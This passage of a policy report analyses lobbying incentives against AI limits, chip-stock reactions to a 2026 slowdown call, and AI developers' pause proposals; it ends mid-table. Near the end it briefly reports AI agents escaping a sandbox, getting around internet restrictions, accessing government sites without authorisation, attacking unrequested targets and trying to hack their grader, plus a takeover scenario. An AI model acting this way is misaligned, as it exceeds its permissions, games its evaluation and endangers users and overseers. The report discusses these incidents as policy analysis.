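Companies also spend far less than the contest model predicts. Those that lobbied against climate policy spent an average of $267,000 a year doing so, according to Leippold and colleagues, and those that lobbied in favour spent $195,000. All the listed oil and gas companies together spent about $262 million against climate policy in 25 years, or roughly $10 million a year. Colgan and colleagues cite a much higher figure, more than $200 million a year on climate-related lobbying by the five largest private oil companies, so the total depends heavily on what one counts. But even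 $200 million is little more than 0.1% of the $150 billion that Meng estimated was at stake, whereas companies in the contest above spend about a fifth of their stake.

Economists call this gap the Tullock paradox. Dickson lists explanations including risk aversion, unequal stakes and the difficulty of acting as a group. Stakes alone therefore don't reliably predict lobbying budgets.

### Remote threats, budgets and free riding

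A few changes to the example show how easily the gap between the ban and the pause can close, reverse or widen.

| Change to the example | Companies spend against the ban | Companies spend against the pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 0.56 |
| The ban has a 2% chance of reaching a vote, the pause 20% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Companies can spend at most 0.5 on either limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Five equal companies decide separately what to spend | 0.70 | 0.04 |
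| Advocates have a stake of 0.05 instead of 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the second row, both sides must spend before they know whether the limit will reach a vote. Each side therefore multiplies its stake by the chance of a vote, and its spending falls in proportion. If the ban has a 2% chance of reaching a vote and the pause has a 20% chance, the companies spend twice as much opposing the pause, even though the ban would cost them six times as much. They would spend equal amounts on the two if the pause were about five times as likely to reach a vote.

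The history of climate politics fits this pattern. According to Colgan and colleagues, owners of fossil fuel assets put little effort into opposing environmentalists from the 1980s to the mid-1990s. They relied on their importance to the economy and were content to cast doubt on the science. They began to mobilise in the late 1990s, as demands for climate policy and the threat to their assets grew.

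A company that can wait has even less reason to spend early. If it holds its money until a vote is certain, it will spend nothing on most bills and the full 2.8 on a ban that reaches a vote. Weak opposition to a bill that is unlikely to pass, such as the Sanders–Casar bill, is therefore poor evidence of how companies would respond if the same bill had majority support. That bill combines a ban with a pause, so a company that objected only to the pause would still have to oppose the whole bill or try to have the pause removed.

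Waiting to lobby is risky because early lobbying can affect whether a vote happens at all. Persuading one committee chair not to schedule a bill may cost much less than persuading half the Senate to reject it. Companies might spend modest sums early to keep a ban off the agenda, and an outside observer could mistake the small amount for indifference.

The difference also disappears if companies can spend only 0.5 opposing either a permanent or a temporary limit. They will spend the full 0.5 in each case, because they would have liked to spend more in both. Lack of cash is unlikely to hold back the largest AI companies. They are more likely to run short of useful ways to spend it, because the law restricts direct donations, legislators have limited time for meetings, and a very expensive campaign could annoy voters. In the example, the company earns 1 a year, so spending 2.8 on one bill would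 use nearly three years of profit.

Free riding, in contrast, reduces lobbying without closing the gap. If five equal companies share the stake of 15 and each decides alone, each counts only its own share of 3. Together they spend what a single company with a stake of 3 would spend. This cuts their spending on the ban by three-quarters, but it cuts their spending on the pause by more than 90%, because a fifth of the pause's small stake gives each company almost no reason to lobby.

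Companies can overcome some of this free riding. Olson thought a few large firms could bargain their way to the amount of lobbying that was best for the group, and firms often pool money through trade associations. Leippold and colleagues note that companies use groups such as the American Petroleum Institute especially to lobby against climate policy. If companies don't cooperate, the one with the most at stake may pay for nearly everything while the others benefit, which Olson called the "exploitation of the great by the small". The most visible opponent of an AI limit might then be the company with by far the most at stake, even if the rest of the industry agreed with it.

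The advocates have a worse free-rider problem, and the last row of the table shows a possible result. Suppose the public would benefit greatly from a limit, but the few people who organise and donate have a combined stake of only 0.05. The companies can then outspend them with about 0.05 against either limit, and they win at least 98% of the time. The size of the companies' loss hardly affects their spending, because they stop once their opponents have little chance. This may be one reason real lobbying budgets are so small compared with what is at stake. It also suggests that spending against a ban would depend heavily on whether its advocates became rich or numerous enough to threaten the companies.

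### A pause that comes up for renewal

A temporary limit may lead to more lobbying fights, each of them smaller. Suppose that every two years, forever, companies had to spend 0.56 on a fight like the one over the two-year pause. At the 12% return used earlier, that spending would be worth about 2.7 today, almost as much as the 2.8 for a single fight over the ban.

That is close to an upper limit for contests of this size, because it assumes that companies must fight again even after they win. If one win settled the matter, they would expect to spend only about 1.2 in total. But companies that expected repeated renewals would also spend more on the first vote. A two-year pause with an 80% chance of renewal each time would cost the example company 7.5, so it would spend 1.8 on the first vote alone.

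Legislators may have their own reasons to prefer repeated votes. The legal scholar Fred McChesney argued that politicians can profit from threatening to harm an industry and then holding back. In *Rent extraction and rent creation in the economic theory of regulation* (1987), he built on Stigler's work by noting that groups organise to avoid losses as well as to obtain gains. Sidak, in *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power*, summarises the later book-length version as saying that, to predict what officials will do, one must assume they collect from private citizens part of the wealth they refrain from taking. A review from the Independent Institute says this supplements older theories in which politicians only passed favours from one group to another. On McChesney's view, a pause that expires every two years gives legislators a threat they can use repeatedly.

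The best-known example of repeated renewal comes from US tax law. Congress has often given businesses tax breaks for a year or two and then extended them as a group, so people call them "tax extenders" (Congressional Research Service, *Expired and Expiring Temporary Tax Provisions (Including "Tax Extenders")*, 2022). Congress passed a "temporary" tax credit for research spending in 1981, and the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, counted 16 extensions of it in 33 years.

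These renewals attract many lobbyists. *Corporate Lobbying on Tax Extenders and the GE Loophole*, a report by Americans for Tax Fairness, which campaigns for companies to pay more tax, counted 1,359 people who lobbied on extenders between January 2011 and September 2013. That was more than a tenth of the federal lobbyists registered in 2013. Vice's *On Top of Everything, the GOP Tax Bill Is a Giveaway* reports that before a hearing on which breaks to keep, Dave Camp, the Republican who chaired the House's tax-writing committee, collected 120 cheques totalling more than $230,000 from the political committees of companies and trade associations with money at stake.

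McChesney's theory would explain these payments, but Congress also has a budgetary reason to make tax breaks temporary. Its rules often require it to offset the cost of a tax break with savings or new revenue, and Tax Policy Center's *What are tax extenders* notes that this is easier for a short extension than for a permanent one. The figures also don't show that companies would have spent less over the years lobbying for a permanent tax break, because nobody has counted the lobbyists for a comparable one.

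If Congress does nothing, a company loses an expiring tax break but escapes an expiring pause. Companies would only have to block the pause's renewal, which is usually easier than passing a bill. They might therefore spend less on each renewal than the tax break example suggests.

The Sanders–Casar pause would create the opposite incentive, because it ends only once the new federal department is operating. Delay would hurt the companies, so they would have reason to lobby for the department's budget and for quick confirmation of its leaders. That would count as lobbying over the pause, though it would help the department begin regulating them.

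Even a permanent ban might not end the lobbying. Companies could ask each new Congress to repeal it, narrow its definitions or cut the budget of the agency that enforces it. Permanence would reduce the number of fights only if companies believed that repeal was hopeless.

### Opposition after a ban takes effect

A ban could become easier to defend with time. Colgan and colleagues assume that political power depends partly on the value of what a group owns, so a policy that destroys that value would weaken the people who want to repeal it. They argue that if climate policy dominates for long enough, its opponents could lose all their political power and the policy would reinforce itself. Owners may also change sides when their assets change. Some carmakers did so when they began to expect profits from electric vehicles.

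Under a permanent ban, investors would write off the loss, and people who bought shares afterwards would have paid a price that already assumed the ban, so both would have less reason to lobby against it. A pause has less of this effect. The owners of a paused company expect to recover its lost value when the pause ends, and they keep their researchers and data centres, so they still have reasons to lobby.

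Even so, repeal would be worth 15 to whoever owned the company in the example, six times the benefit of ending the pause. That incentive would fade only as the company lost the ability to resume work, with researchers taking other jobs and nobody replacing ageing equipment. A coal mine can lose most of that ability once it has closed and the miners have left. Frontier AI companies would probably keep more of their political strength, because trained models can be stored for years at almost no cost, and Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon would still have other large businesses. If developers in another country carried on, American companies would also continue to see from their progress what repeal was worth.

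Climate policy creates businesses that profit from it, such as solar companies, which can then lobby to keep it. In *Existential Politics*, Green considers the owners of these businesses still too few and politically weak, and proposes using international tax, finance and trade rules to create more of them. A ban on superintelligence would mostly lack this source of support. It might help some firms whose work advanced AI would otherwise replace, but it would not create an industry comparable to solar power.

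Governments can also pay owners for what they lose. Colgan and colleagues note that Britain's Parliament compensated slave owners when it abolished slavery, though they stress that the comparison with climate change is only an analogy. Compensation can reduce owners' resistance before a law passes, when that resistance is strongest. An industry's gradual weakening starts only after the law passes, so it could help a ban on superintelligence survive but could not help it pass Congress.

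## Why do chipmakers and investors oppose even a slowdown?

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on developers to slow the improvement of frontier models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, supported him. Neither Congress nor any regulator had ordered a slowdown, but when US markets opened on Monday, investors sold shares in nearly all the companies that supply chips and equipment for AI data centres.

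### The market on 14 September

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 US-listed chip companies, closed down 5.86%, its largest fall since 1 July. All 30 companies fell, according to 金融界's *AI“降速”呼声引爆芯片股抛售潮* (2026), published on a Chinese financial news site. Nvidia fell 3.36%, which cut its market value by $176.6 billion to $5.08 trillion, according to 郑's *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股,英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026). SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that owns a large stake in OpenAI and most of the chip designer Arm, fell about 11%.

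| Group | Change at the close on 14 September |
|---|---|
| Chip companies | Nvidia −3.36%, AMD −4.40%, Broadcom −4.77%, Intel −5.59%, Arm −9.74% |
| Makers of chip-making and testing equipment | ASML −7.25%, Lam Research more than −8%, Teradyne −13.30% |
| Memory makers | SanDisk −4.98%, Micron −5.25%, SK Hynix −7.60% |
| Optical parts and fibre for data centres | Coherent −12.73%, Corning −13.74% |
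| Hyperscalers | Alphabet +3.22%, Meta +2.71%, Microsoft +1.97%, Amazon −1.26% |
| Cybersecurity companies | CrowdStrike +13.85%, Palo Alto Networks +13.1% |

Three of the four hyperscalers had risen in the morning, and their gains grew during the day. Alphabet's gain went from almost 2% to 3.22%, and Meta's from about 1.4% to 2.71%, according to closing prices in 钛媒体's *美股收评*, a Chinese market summary. Amazon fell, but by much less than the chipmakers.

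The S&P 500 lost only 0.48%. Its technology shares fell 1.67%, while its communication services shares, which include Alphabet and Meta, rose 2.79%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Investors seem to have moved money from some AI companies to others rather than abandoning AI.

Investors had other bad news to react to. 정 (2026), in *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향*, reported that the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds passed 5% during the day, its highest since October 2023, before ending at 4.987%. Saudi Arabia had shut down a major oil pipeline, and Brent crude closed at $105.68 a barrel. Traders put the chance of a Federal Reserve rate rise that week at around 90%. Bank of America shares fell 5% after its chief executive gave a weak forecast for the quarter. Altman had just said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, which was bad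 news for SoftBank whether or not AI slowed down.

The fall in the chip index is therefore a poor measure of what investors thought a slowdown would cost. The gap between chipmakers and hyperscalers is better evidence, because higher interest rates and expensive oil would normally hurt both, but it could also have other causes. 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数跌6%,报11114.65点* (2026) appeared alongside a story about rumoured progress on self-improving AI at Google DeepMind, which Alphabet owns. Nvidia had already lost about 5% over the four previous trading days. By June, investors had also borrowed a record $1.5 trillion to buy US shares, and borrowers sometimes have to sell when prices drop, which makes a fall larger.

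A share price also doesn't distinguish how bad an event would be from how likely it is. A 6% fall could mean that investors were certain of a 6% loss or saw a one-in-five chance of a 30% loss.

### The weeks that followed

The chip index recovered its whole loss by the end of that week. It rose 3.14% on Thursday and 2.78% on Friday, then another 6.27% the following week, its fourth weekly rise in a row, 钛媒体 reported. On 6 October it closed at 13,217.82, about 12% above its level before Amodei's call.

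Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson had offered a possible reason on the first day. He told Roytburg that the developers had not announced a moratorium on training, and "until they say that, they're not actually slowing down". If investors came to agree with him, they would have bought back the chip shares without changing their minds about what a real slowdown would do.

Hyperscalers gained while chipmakers lost on 14 September, but this was a reaction to particular news and did not become a lasting pattern. Meta and Microsoft did fall on Friday 18 September, as they would if hyperscalers lost whenever chip shares recovered. But on Thursday 17 September, 钛媒体 listed gains of more than 1% for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alongside the rise in chip shares.

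Several other falls in the same index were as large or larger.

| Date in 2026 | Change in the chip index | Explanation reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Early July | −12% in two days | Investors moved from chip shares to software |
| 14 September | −5.86% | Calls for an AI slowdown, with rising interest rates and oil prices |
| 7–16 October | −15.7% over eight trading days | The cost of financing AI |
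| 5 November | −12.25% | Doubts about AI spending after the midterm elections |

The July explanation comes from *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (Constantin, 2026). On 16 October the PHLX Semiconductor Index closed at 11,137, almost exactly where it had stood after the slowdown call (EconoTimes, 2026, *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close*). By the start of December, chip stocks had fallen more than 10% for a second straight month, which had last happened in 2008 (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). The index fell another 6.4% on 4 December, a day after climbing back above 10,000 (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*). Chip shares are so volatile that a 6% fall alone is not strong evidence of anything.

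The Sanders–Casar bill had no visible effect on share prices. Nvidia's market value rose from $5.49 trillion on 27 August to $5.55 trillion on 4 September, the day after Sanders and Casar announced the bill. On 24 September, the day after they introduced it, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq hardly moved and Nvidia fell 0.41%, according to the Chinese news site TMTPost. The chip index rose strongly that week.

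Investors could have hated the bill and still reacted this way. If the bill would halve the value of chip companies, and introducing it raised its chance of becoming law by one percentage point, chip shares should have fallen by 0.5%. Nobody could detect a fall that small in an index that often moved by 3% in a day.

Politics may have had more influence in November. International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026) attributed the fall of 5 November to investors reassessing the AI boom after a "blue wave" of Democratic victories. Nvidia fell 9.3% that day and AMD 17.3%. The Magnificent Seven technology companies, which include Nvidia and all four hyperscalers, lost a combined $1 trillion. Investors may have thought that a more Democratic Congress would be more likely to limit AI, but the election could also have changed their expectations about taxes, energy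 or government borrowing. A hyperscaler might benefit from spending less if AI stayed profitable, but not if investors started to doubt that AI would make money at all.

### Chip sales and the growth of computing capacity

A chipmaker's sales depend mainly on how fast its customers are expanding. Suppose the world's data centres contain 100 units of computing capacity. Each year, their owners buy 20 units to replace chips that are worn out or obsolete, and this year they buy another 40 to expand, so chip sales are 60 units. If they stop expanding, they buy only the 20 replacements. Sales fall by two-thirds, even though no customer has closed a data centre or lost revenue.

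In general, if a fraction d of capacity K wears out each year and capacity grows at a rate g, then:

chip sales = (d + g) × K

Economists call this the accelerator effect. It makes sellers of long-lived equipment vulnerable to small changes in their customers' plans. If growth halves to 20%, chip sales in the example fall from 60 to 40.

The next table follows several kinds of limit over three years.

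| What happens to computing capacity | Chip sales in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 40% a year | 60 | 84 | 118 | 262 |
| Grows by 20% a year | 40 | 48 | 58 | 146 |
| Stops growing for two years, then grows by 40% | 20 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Stops growing for two years, then catches up fully | 20 | 20 | 194 | 234 |
| Stops growing permanently | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

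A temporary halt to expansion costs the chipmaker exactly as much as a permanent one for the first two years, and far less after that. Managers who expect investors to judge them on the next few quarters would therefore have almost as much reason to fight a temporary halt as a permanent one.

A pause costs a chipmaker less if customers later make the purchases they skipped. The chipmaker then loses only about a tenth of its three-year sales, but its factories would have to produce more than three times their original output in the third year. That is probably impossible, since new chip factories take years to build, so a real chipmaker would end up somewhere between the two middle cases.

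Pacing can be worse for a chipmaker than a pause, even though it sounds like the mildest limit. If capacity grew by 20% a year indefinitely, total chip sales over five years would be 298, compared with 302 if growth stopped for two years and then returned to 40%. The gap would widen every year after that. A permanent ban on superintelligence would not reduce the chipmaker's sales if customers kept expanding their data centres to run ordinary models. So for a chipmaker, how much a limit slows construction may matter more than how long it lasts.

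Investors' high expectations add to the problem. On 27 August, Nvidia forecast revenue growth of about 70% for its 2028 financial year, and its market value rose by $441.5 billion in a day, according to 郑. The gain was two and a half times the value it lost on 14 September. In the example, chip sales grow by 40% a year if customers' capacity also grows by 40% a year. For sales to grow by 70%, customers would have to expand capacity by 53% the following year. Real revenue also depends on prices and market share, but shareholders who have paid for that much growth could lose money even if customers kept expanding at their present pace.

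The same reasoning applies even more strongly to equipment makers. A chip factory needs extra machines only if it plans to make more chips than last year, so orders would fall sharply if chip sales merely stopped growing. This may be why shares in Teradyne, Lam Research and ASML each fell more than twice as much as Nvidia's on 14 September.

### The hyperscalers' savings

In the example, hyperscalers no longer pay for the 40 units that chipmakers no longer sell. Luria argues on this basis that a slowdown would hurt Nvidia and CoreWeave far more than Microsoft or Google. He compared it to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic. Amazon kept using its existing warehouses, and its leftover cash rose sharply.

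A slowdown should raise hyperscalers' share prices only if investors think the extra data centres would have earned too little to justify their cost. Companies might overspend like this if they feared falling behind their rivals, and a slowdown that applied to all of them would remove that fear. Some investors evidently suspected such overspending in September, though the fall in Amazon's shares suggests that they did not see every hyperscaler the same way.

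Existing leases would limit this gain, as would Alphabet's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic. But the gain would still offset some of the hyperscalers' losses from a slowdown, while chipmakers and neoclouds would mostly have no such offset.

Some companies outside the AI supply chain might also gain. Shares in the business software companies ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday rose between 4% and 7.4% on 14 September, plausibly because investors had feared AI would replace their products. Cybersecurity shares may have risen because Amodei made his call after alarming demonstrations of what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and companies that worry about attacks buy more protection.

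### Would demand for chips fall?

Some observers dispute that slower AI development would reduce demand for chips. 金融界's *费城半导体一夜暴跌近6%,AI“减速”吓崩了谁?* (2026) distinguishes between releasing models less often, ending the rapid expansion of training, and cutting spending on data centres. Less frequent releases would do chipmakers little harm, while cuts in data centre spending would affect orders throughout the industry. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein argued on the day of the sell-off that a slowdown did not imply lower investment in computing power.

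Their view is reasonable because data centres also run the models that people already use. Suppose that 40 of the 100 units of capacity train new models and 60 serve customers. If training stops expanding but use of existing models still grows by 40%, owners buy 24 units to meet that growth and 20 to replace old ones. Chip sales fall from 60 units to 44, a much smaller drop than in the original example.

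If training stopped completely, developers could switch the 40 idle training units to serving customers, who would need 84 units in the first year. After wear, 80 of the original 100 units would remain, so the owners would buy only 4. Sales would recover to about 50 in the second year, once the spare capacity had run out. A short, strict pause on training could therefore hurt chipmakers badly for a year even if AI use kept growing. These figures assume that training chips can also serve customers and that demand keeps growing without better models. The assumption about demand is as uncertain for chipmakers as it is for Anthropic.

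Recent sales offer some support for Bernstein. Global chip sales reached $172.6 billion in September, up 147% from a year earlier and 7.9% from August, according to industry figures in EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026). But customers had placed many of those orders long before Amodei's call, and no binding slowdown followed it. The figures show that talk of a slowdown did not immediately reduce demand, but they are little evidence of how a government-enforced slowdown would affect it.

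Dan Ives, a technology analyst known for his optimism about AI companies, also argued for calm. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, he wrote, software companies, Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up. He added that China was not slowing, and that one of its leading developers, Z.AI, had raised another $5 billion that weekend. Chipmakers would lose some orders from OpenAI and Anthropic but gain others from their rivals.

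That argument is strongest against a voluntary slowdown by two or three companies. It fails for a pause that binds every developer in the United States, except to the extent that foreign developers buy more American chips, and it would fail completely for a global pause. Investors who agree with Ives should therefore worry much more about legislation or a treaty than about a chief executive's essay.

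### Jensen Huang's case

Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and has led it for most of its history, is the most prominent chip executive to speak against a slowdown. He stepped down in November 2026, but Nvidia reinstated him as chief executive later that month.

In early September he argued that cybersecurity would probably become AI's next big use. 郑 reports that companies will need AI to defend themselves as it helps attackers find and exploit software flaws faster. On this view, slowing AI down would delay the best protection along with some of the danger.

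At a public event on 14 September, Huang praised the courage of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the century. But he agreed that people calling for a slowdown had complicated motives and said the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety.

Developers already work on capabilities and safety at the same time, but whether the choice between them is false depends on how fast each advances. Altman said that week that OpenAI could not push capabilities much further without more progress on safety. If he was right, developers do have to choose, at least for a while, unless more money and staff could speed up the safety work. Defence against cyberattacks is also the example that most favours Huang's argument, because companies can repair software after an attack. The argument is a weaker answer to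 Coxon, who feared a disaster that nobody would survive.

Huang disagreed with Amodei before the September sell-off. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, he said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and that people who want AI to be safe should develop it in the open. No slowdown threatened Nvidia's near-term sales at the time, which is some evidence that he did not invent these views to protect the share price.

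### Venture investors and David Sacks

Venture capital firms buy stakes in young companies, hoping to sell those stakes for much more. One of the largest, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in AI developers including OpenAI, xAI and the French company Mistral. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen made the case against limits in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that AI would make people healthier, better educated and more productive, and that people who fear AI will decide to kill humanity misunderstand what software is. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published later that year, he wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, because it would delay medical and safety advances that could have prevented them.

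Andreessen also borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's theory about the American ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because they could sell illegal alcohol at a high price. Andreessen thinks AI regulation has both kinds of supporter, and the bootleggers are large AI companies that want government protection from start-ups and free, open models.

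David Sacks, a venture investor who has advised President Trump on AI, made the accusation more directly in October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture, as Stigler described it, is an industry using regulation for its own benefit. That August, Sacks had also argued that predictions of a sudden leap to superintelligence had failed, since several companies' models were improving at similar speeds and none had pulled far ahead.

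Anthropic has warned investors that AI may soon dramatically speed up its own progress, which weakens that second argument. The accusation of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss, but it applies to some limits much better than others. The charters in the Sanders–Casar bill could protect large companies, because start-ups would find it harder to pay for the paperwork and wait for approval. A permanent ban on superintelligence would stop Anthropic, too, from selling it, so the ban would give Anthropic no obvious advantage over competitors that want to build it.

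### China, growth and existing law

Opponents most often argue that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will overtake them. Trump, who resisted the September calls for more oversight, often describes AI as a race. Amodei, who wanted a slowdown, also told CBS on 13 September that China might not join one, according to 정. Since even a supporter of a slowdown raised the problem, it is more than an excuse that chip companies use.

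The argument about losing the race to China is stronger against some limits than others. A two-year American pause would let Chinese developers catch up if they were less than two years behind and could get enough chips. A permanent American ban would let them overtake however far behind they started. An international limit that both countries could verify would avoid the problem. Nvidia's position is awkward because Huang has also campaigned against US restrictions on selling chips to China. He said in Taipei in May 2025 that the restrictions had failed because they encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. He may be right, but selling more Nvidia chips to China might also speed up Chinese AI developers, which would concern anyone who fears losing the race.

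The economic argument against a slowdown concerns both the benefits of AI and the investment needed to build it. Emmanuel Cau, head of European equity strategy at Barclays, said in September that investors were asking whether companies would cut capital spending for the sake of AI safety, and how that would affect global growth and share prices. A sudden halt to data centre construction would eliminate jobs in building, electrical equipment and chip manufacturing, not just at AI companies. It would also eventually free money, workers and electricity for other uses. The benefits lost would depend on how much people could still gain from existing models.

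Andreessen Horowitz has also argued that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI, mainly through existing law, and leave model development alone. Fraud, discrimination and breaking into computers are illegal whether or not they involve AI. This approach puts little burden on developers and lets prosecutors act on harm that has occurred.

Supporters of limits on development worry about a different kind of harm, one that courts may be unable to remedy. Courts punish people or order compensation after the damage, which works only if someone can still pay and someone is left to receive the money. Anthropic has warned that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, existing liability law probably could not compensate for it either. Opponents could reply that such an incident is too unlikely to justify the cost of prevention. Much of the dispute depends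 on how likely the incident is, which existing law cannot settle.

### Telling arguments from interests

Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, and Andreessen Horowitz would have to wait longer to sell its shares. These incentives don't make their arguments wrong or insincere. People who think AI is safe and immensely useful are more likely to invest in it or work for a chipmaker, so many of the industry's opponents of limits are probably sincere. Their financial interests may still affect which arguments they notice and how carefully they check them.

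Someone who opposes an American pause only because of China should support a pause that also binds China. Nvidia, however, has a financial reason to prefer an American pause to a worldwide one, because it might still be able to sell chips to developers in other countries. Huang's opinion of a verified worldwide pause would therefore reveal more about his reasons than his opinion of an American one.

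Venture investors have more varied interests than chipmakers. A venture fund usually has about ten years to return money to its backers, so delay alone can be expensive. If a fund wants to earn 25% a year and a pause postpones the sale of a stake by two years at the same price, the stake is worth 36% less to the fund today. But many funds also own start-ups that build products on other companies' models. A pause could help some of those start-ups by delaying stronger models that would make their products unnecessary.

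In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz also invested in Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever had founded that year with superintelligence as its only planned product. A two-year pause would delay that plan, while a permanent ban, even a narrow one, would make it illegal. The company's investors therefore have a much stronger reason than Nvidia's investors do to care whether a limit is permanent.

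## Which AI developers have asked for a slowdown, and on what terms?

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all said that frontier AI should advance more slowly. They disagree, or have said little, about how much more slowly, whether their rivals must slow down too, and what should happen if China does not. None of them has called for a permanent ban on superintelligence.

### Statements before June 2026

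AI executives at first treated a slowdown as something for the future. In February 2023 Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, an OpenAI essay, that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit growth in the computing power they used for new models. Musk went further in March by signing the open letter calling for a pause, but in July he announced xAI, his own AI company.

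Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause "made little sense" in 2023. The models of the time could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, he writes, so researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

In January 2026, Hassabis supported a pause on the condition that other companies and countries paused too. The Sanders–Casar bill would meet only part of that condition, because it would bind his American rivals but no one in China.

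### Anthropic's June proposal

On 4 June 2026 the Anthropic Institute published *When AI Builds Itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. According to Fortune (2026), they reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. They thought this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design, build and train their own successors.

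Favaro and Clark wrote that if the world could effectively slow this development, "we think that would likely be a good thing". EM360Tech reports that their conditions would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to take part and to agree in advance when a pause starts, when it ends and who checks compliance. Without such an agreement, less cautious companies or states could use the pause to catch up, as heise online's *Skynet scenario* explains. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic pointed to arms-control agreements as a model but gave few specifics.

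Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of pausing but did not ask anyone to pause yet, so Fortune overstated their position when it described this as a call for an industry-wide pause. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, also treated it as a revived call for a pause. The group objected that people who once predicted human extinction now predict mass unemployment, although US unemployment was only 4.3%. But the unemployment rate has little bearing on Favaro and Clark's worry, which was about losing control of AI.

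Amodei wanted policy to move faster. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also published that month, compared governments to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A global pause mechanism would need many slow-moving governments to agree, so Anthropic's condition was unlikely to be met soon.

### The employees' statement

On 28 July employees of several frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (the use of AI to do AI research). They said that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that no one yet has the technical or legal means to slow everyone at once.

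The number of signatories grew quickly. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The next day, Nolan (2026) reported that more than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta had signed. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later counted 1,324 signatories.

Signatories senior enough to influence their companies included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta had made chief scientist of its superintelligence laboratory in 2025. Zhao wrote that AI was advancing at a rate society might not be ready for. Altman said he agreed with many of the statement's principles and that OpenAI researchers had helped draft it, according to Fortune (2026).

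The signatories did not propose a speed, a start date or a pause, so someone who wanted development to continue at full speed until the tools existed could have signed. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wanted more than the text required. He hoped developers would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

### OpenAI's halts in August and September

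OpenAI paused frontier training before any of these proposals took effect. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company did so and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a model. The pause reportedly lasted two weeks. OpenAI was also slowing the release of new models, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*.

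OpenAI disclosed in November that it had paused training and evaluation of its strongest models in September. This may have been a second halt or a continuation of the first. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report based on one by TechCrunch, links the September pause to a series of security incidents. In one, an AI agent in training got around OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and used a public chatbot service, which exposed users' images. Other incidents involved unauthorised access to government websites.

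No law required OpenAI to pause in September, and no rival paused with it. The company said the pause did real harm to its competitive position, according to 凤凰网's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026). It also complained that it had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed the same standards. A developer can evidently stop alone for a few weeks, but OpenAI did so to fix urgent problems, so its pause is little guide to how long it would stop as a precaution.

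By early September, Altman had told staff that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work and had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also delayed its Astra model to strengthen safeguards. But by 11 September Astra was on sale, and usage was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

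### Amodei's three steps

Amodei gave two reasons for his call on 12 September. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets no one had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet by hijacking huge numbers of computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

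He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

| Step | What would happen | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders, such as the research group METR, get lasting, employee-like access to a developer and report on its safety practices and incidents | Anthropic committed to this alone and wants governments to require it of its rivals |
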